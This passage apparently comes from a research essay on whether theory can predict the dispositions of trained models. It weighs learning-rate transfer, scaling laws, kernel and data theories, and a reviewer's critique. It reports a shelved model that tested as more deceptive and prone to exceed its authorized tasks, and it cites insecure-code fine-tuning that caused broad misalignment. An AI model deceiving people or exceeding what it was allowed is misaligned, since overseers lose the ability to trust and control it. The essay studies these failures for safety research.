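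In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, without naming them. The model had also improved in some ways, such as being less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

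OpenAI found these dispositions by testing a model it had already trained. The reports do not say whether anyone had forecast them. A law for deception, fitted to earlier models, might have predicted the increase.

Such a law would forecast how much of a known behaviour appears. The other laws in this section do the same, but from the amount of optimization, the number of prompts, or the size of the model or the data. In each case, researchers first name the behaviour and decide how to score it. A theory that predicts which behaviour will appear would have to derive it from the data and the training method, even if nobody had thought of scoring it.

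The difference might matter less if the list of known behaviours were long. A developer who could easily forecast hundreds of dispositions for every dataset would have caught many surprises. Emergent misalignment might have been one of them, since hostility to humans is an old worry and would probably have been on the list. Chen and colleagues cover 16 failure modes. They suggest, but have not tested, that a dataset's strongest push towards any of these might also warn of failures not on the list.

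A list is least useful for dispositions that look like success during training. In the maze example, a developer could measure how strongly agents of different sizes seek red objects and fit a curve to extrapolate to a larger agent, but would find no reason in the agent's training record to measure the effect of colour.

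## What the cases share, and whether the successes carry over to dispositions

The table answers the introduction's four questions for each case.

| Case | What is predicted | Needed first | Would other data change it? | Off-distribution behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate across widths (μP) | Exponents | Best learning rate of a small model | No | No |
| Learning rate across batch sizes | Exponents | Best learning rate at one batch size | No | No |
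| Sharpness at the edge of stability | A number, $2/\eta$ | Nothing | No | No |
| Critical batch size | A rough number | Gradient noise during a run | Yes | No |
| Final loss | A number | Losses of smaller models | Yes | No |
| Data exponent for language | An exponent | Correlations in the text, losses of trained models | Yes | No |
| Task scores | A number | Scores of smaller models | Yes | Only on the chosen task |
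| Central flow | All the weights | More computation than training takes | Yes | In principle |
| Kernel regression | The learned function | The kernel and the training set | Yes | Yes, if the kernel stays fixed |
| Convolutional diffusion models | Individual images | The training set, patch sizes from the trained network | Yes | No, only new images from the usual noise |
| Word representations | Positions of word vectors | Word counts, sometimes one fitted rate | Yes | No |
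| Reward overoptimization | A curve | Scores from optimization runs | Probably | Partly |
| Rare behaviours | The highest probability among many prompts | A finished model and a sample of prompts | Yes | No, only more prompts of the same kind |
| Effects of fine-tuning | The probability that a failure mode increases | Earlier fine-tuning runs, ratings of the dataset | Yes | Yes, for 16 named failure modes |

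The learning-rate rules and the sharpness threshold hold for practically any dataset, and using them requires tuning at most one learning rate. Predictions that depend on what the network learns take more work. They require training smaller models, counting words, examining the finished network or processing the whole training set.

Part of this pattern follows from logic. A forecast of dispositions needs some input that differs between datasets, and somebody has to obtain it.

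Kernel regression comes closest to being an exception. It predicts the learned function's value on any input without a trained network, but only while the features stay fixed. The word theory derives the circular arrangement of month representations from simple counts, but it doesn't cover behaviour. Aggregate theories can therefore predict some quantities that depend on what is learned, but no theory in the table takes little compute to use, allows for feature learning and also predicts behaviour off-distribution.

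The fine-tuning forecaster predicts dispositions before training, but its most useful input is a language model's judgement of the dataset, and it includes no theory of how training works.

### The argument for extension

Simon and colleagues count "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the concrete goals of their programme. They expect that a theory identifying the important variables in a large model would make oversight easier, because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also think theory could support mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and explain why a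 circuit forms at all, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they have.

This version of the argument doesn't require a formula that predicts deception from the learning rate. Physics supports biology, and biology supports psychology. Simon and colleagues note that knowledge of electromagnetism gave many applied fields optical and radiological tools, and a doctor can use an X-ray without a physical theory of the patient.

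They also concede that their programme is the farthest from a model's goals, and they expect it to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". Their claim is therefore that theory will help other people study dispositions, and hyperparameter transfer is some evidence that theory can be useful in this way.

A bolder version is that aggregate quantities could predict dispositions directly. Simon and colleagues compare hyperparameters to the Reynolds number, which an engineer calculates from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. It indicates whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent without the engineer having to solve for the fluid's motion.

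In some networks, one aggregate number determines whether the network learns features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. A constant multiplies the larger network's output. When the constant was 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. When it was 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. If a similar number determined whether a model became deceptive, developers would want to know it.

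But the constant did not determine which features the network learned. The three directions came from the network that produced the training data.

### The argument for insensitivity

Hyperparameter transfer works because μP's exponents do not depend on what the network learns. If they changed with the data, engineers would have to measure them again for every new dataset, and μP would lose most of its value. The success of transfer is therefore weak evidence that theorists can predict quantities that do depend on what the network learns.

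*The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) recounts a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the real ones, and one reached 95.2% accuracy on the ImageNet training images. The same kind of network does well on new images when trained on correct labels, but can do no better than chance when trained on random ones. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture and the training method is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one network generalizes and the other doesn't.

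The insecure-code experiments have the same structure, because only the users' requests differed between the two training sets.

Regularities in a network's representations can also be insensitive to what the classes are. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, which often appears late in the training of classifiers. The last layer's representations of each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages end up equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. The triangle would be the same whether the classes were cats, dogs and horses or safe, risky and lethal chemicals.

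Simon and colleagues welcome such universal behaviour because behaviour found in many systems should depend only on the features those systems share. By the same reasoning, universal behaviour can't explain why one model is honest and another is not.

Aggregate theory may still succeed on dispositions, but its best-known successes give little reason to expect it to.

### The review and its comments

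*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a post by LawrenceC on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. LawrenceC also thinks that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about. This is fair for the circle of months and the edge of stability, but less so for μP, whose exponents came before the experiments that tested them.

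LawrenceC's main safety objection to learning mechanics is that it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so can't be used to audit one. This seems right about algorithms, but forecasting dispositions requires only the function that a network computes. The diffusion theory predicts that function quite accurately without showing how the network computes it. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave an answer would still need interpretability.

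One commenter agreed that the theory has had little to do with the best language models but thought this was informative. If good theories of the learning process can't explain these models, then much of what needs explaining is probably in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work doesn't explain a brain but shows how much of its complexity must come from the way neurons are organized.

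The commenter also compared deep learning to materials. Almost any large collection of particles can behave like a gas, whatever the details of their interactions, but a material's fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample. The commenter expects deep learning to span a spectrum between these extremes, and finds that most of theory's successes so far are at the end where details matter little.

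Engineers can predict fracture strength. In a brittle material, strength is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the length of the worst crack, so a crack four times as long halves the strength. The law is general, but engineers have to inspect the sample to use it. A theory of dispositions might work the same way if someone knew what to inspect.

The commenter admitted that nobody knows this yet for data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could work that out in advance from only a loss function for each task.

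LawrenceC replied with three objections:

- The theory of 2016 was also mathematically sophisticated and also failed. The random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalization must refer to the data, so the theory of 2026 deserves no extra credit for revealing it.
- The useful insights didn't need heavy mathematics. Simple toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, led to interpretability tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production.
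- If a theory of learning has not been useful, there is little reason to expect a theory of data to be. Generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

The history in the first objection is correct. The random-label experiment showed that generalization depends on the data. Newer theory, including μP and the sharpness threshold, has identified particular quantities that hardly depend on the data. The commenter wanted this division of labour from theory. The third objection is the most serious because it applies to any proposal to rescue the theory by adding data. LawrenceC closed by saying that deep learning theory had not failed badly enough to rule out the learning process as part of the explanation.

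There was a similar exchange under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, also by LawrenceC. A theorist imagined people before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth. The theorist argued that abandoning their physics would have been a mistake, even though it explained only fragments of the problem, because later physics grew out of those fragments. LawrenceC answered that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. Deep learning has statistical regularities such as scaling laws, but only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems.

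LawrenceC nevertheless wants much more research on theory, and mainly objects that the goals of learning mechanics are too modest. After further reading, LawrenceC became slightly more optimistic. PulseAugur's *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* summarizes the follow-up post, which singles out the work on infinitely wide networks that still learn features. μP came out of this work, so the added optimism is about the theory's quality, not its relevance to dispositions.

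### How much a success should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should matter. Let $E$ be the claim that aggregate theory will eventually forecast the dispositions of large models, and $N$ the claim that it won't. After a result $R$,

$$\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(N \mid R)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(R \mid N)}$$

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% probability, that $E$ is true. (All the probabilities here are invented for illustration.) If $E$ and $N$ both give a result a probability of 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 3 even after ten more results like it. If $E$ gives a result a probability of 0.6 and $N$ gives it only 0.2, the ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 1 to 1 and the probability of $E$ rises to 50%. If that result had not appeared, the ratio would have been $0.4/0.8$, and the probability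 of $E$ would have fallen to about 14%.

Learning-rate transfer, the batch-size rules and the sharpness threshold would be expected under either claim. So would accurate forecasts of the loss. The loss depends on the data, but it is an average, and doubting that theory can predict dispositions gives no reason to doubt that averages are predictable. The agreement between kernel regression and very wide networks also does little to distinguish the claims, since mathematicians have proved it in the infinite-width limit. It was more surprising that feature-learning networks still learned the components of a task in the order that the kernel predicted.

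The diffusion and word theories are the best candidates for a ratio of about 3. Someone who believed theory could never predict what a network learns would hardly have expected a formula without weights to reproduce individual pictures. But 3 may be too high, because the networks were small, their training data was fixed, and the diffusion theory was less accurate for networks with attention. The experts' failure to foresee emergent misalignment is weak evidence either way, because they had no theory with which to calculate it.

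It would also be wrong to multiply the ratios as if the successes were independent, because both theories rely on training data that don't change during training. Once one theory has succeeded, the other's success is less surprising under either claim. If the second success then has probability 0.8 under $E$ and 0.6 under $N$, the two successes together multiply the odds by $3 \times 0.8/0.6 = 4$ instead of $3 \times 3 = 9$.

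Selection weakens the evidence further. Suppose theorists try to predict ten quantities, and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success under $E$ and 20% under $N$. The probability of at least one success is nearly 100% under $E$ and 89% under $N$, so someone who hears only that at least one attempt succeeded should raise the odds of $E$ over $N$ by just 12%. This matters because theorists search for the few statistics that obey simple laws and seldom publish a list of the ones that did not.

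A test can be valuable even if the prediction will probably fail. Suppose a theorist tried to predict from the training data, before any fine-tuning, which of the two insecure-code datasets would cause broad misalignment, and to derive the rate. The chance of success might be 30% under $E$ and 2% under $N$. A success would then multiply the odds of $E$ over $N$ by 15, while a failure would reduce them by only about 29%.

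### Putting the data into the theory

A position between the two readings is that aggregate quantities can reflect what a network learns once the theory includes statistics of the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment depends on such a theory. They consider standard testing insufficient to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, because networks that do equally well on the training set can generalize differently. They want statistical foundations that connect the structure of the data to the structure inside the model, and both to how the model generalizes.

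Simon and colleagues also say the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. They ask whether a small set of statistics might be enough to predict what a model learns, and whether that set changes with the model or the stage of training.

The red-door mazes show that predicting what an agent will learn takes both a theory of data and a theory of learning, so the commenter and LawrenceC were each partly right. When every door is red, colour and shape predict reward equally well, so a theory of data alone can't predict which one the agent will follow, as LawrenceC's remark about the rock implies. A theory of learning also has to take the data into account, because a few blue doors in training can reverse the result.

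Some aggregate laws already leave room for content. One that Simon and colleagues describe, the neural feature ansatz, relates a trained network's first-layer weights $W_1$ to the sensitivity of its output $f$ to the input $x$:

$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f\, (\nabla_x f)^\top\big]$$

If a network outputs $(9r + d)/10$, where $r$ marks red objects and $d$ marks doors, its sensitivities are 0.9 to colour and 0.1 to shape. The law then implies that its first-layer weights for colour are typically nine times as large as those for shape. The ratio is reversed for a network that seeks doors. The law holds for both networks, but their weights and sensitivities distinguish them. It is only a rule of thumb, though often an accurate one. Because it relates two properties of an existing network, it would help someone inspect a network rather than predict how one will turn out.

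Forecasting may be easiest for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning, meaning that their outputs change almost linearly with their weights. This makes it more plausible that theorists could forecast the effects of fine-tuning from the pretrained model's kernel. They already use such kernels for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Data attribution is done after training, but a forecast of dispositions would have to use the kernel before fine-tuning begins. It is unknown whether the linear approximation is accurate enough to predict emergent misalignment.

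The choice of statistics is a harder problem. Theorists best understand the statistics that many datasets share, such as Zipf's law, the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages. Simon and colleagues suggest that these shared properties partly explain why one training method works on so many kinds of data, and that they leave only the finer differences between datasets to be learned. Dispositions probably depend on those finer differences. For the two insecure-code datasets, a table of word frequencies would show that the requests differ, but not that they differ in intent. A theory of data that covered only the shared statistics would be insensitive to such differences, as μP is.

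A statistic that captured intent might be impossible to write as a formula. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can write down a function that separates cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A trained network might also be able to measure intent. An aggregate theory could then use a language model's rating of the dataset, like those Chen and colleagues used, just as the gas law uses a temperature without describing how the thermometer works.

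Nobody has built such a theory. It would need an equation, derived rather than fitted, that predicts the trained model's behaviour from the rating. It would also depend on the language model that does the rating. In the red-door mazes, that model would have to notice that the training data never separate colour from shape. If it assumed that the agent was learning to find doors, as a person easily might, the theory would start from the wrong rating.
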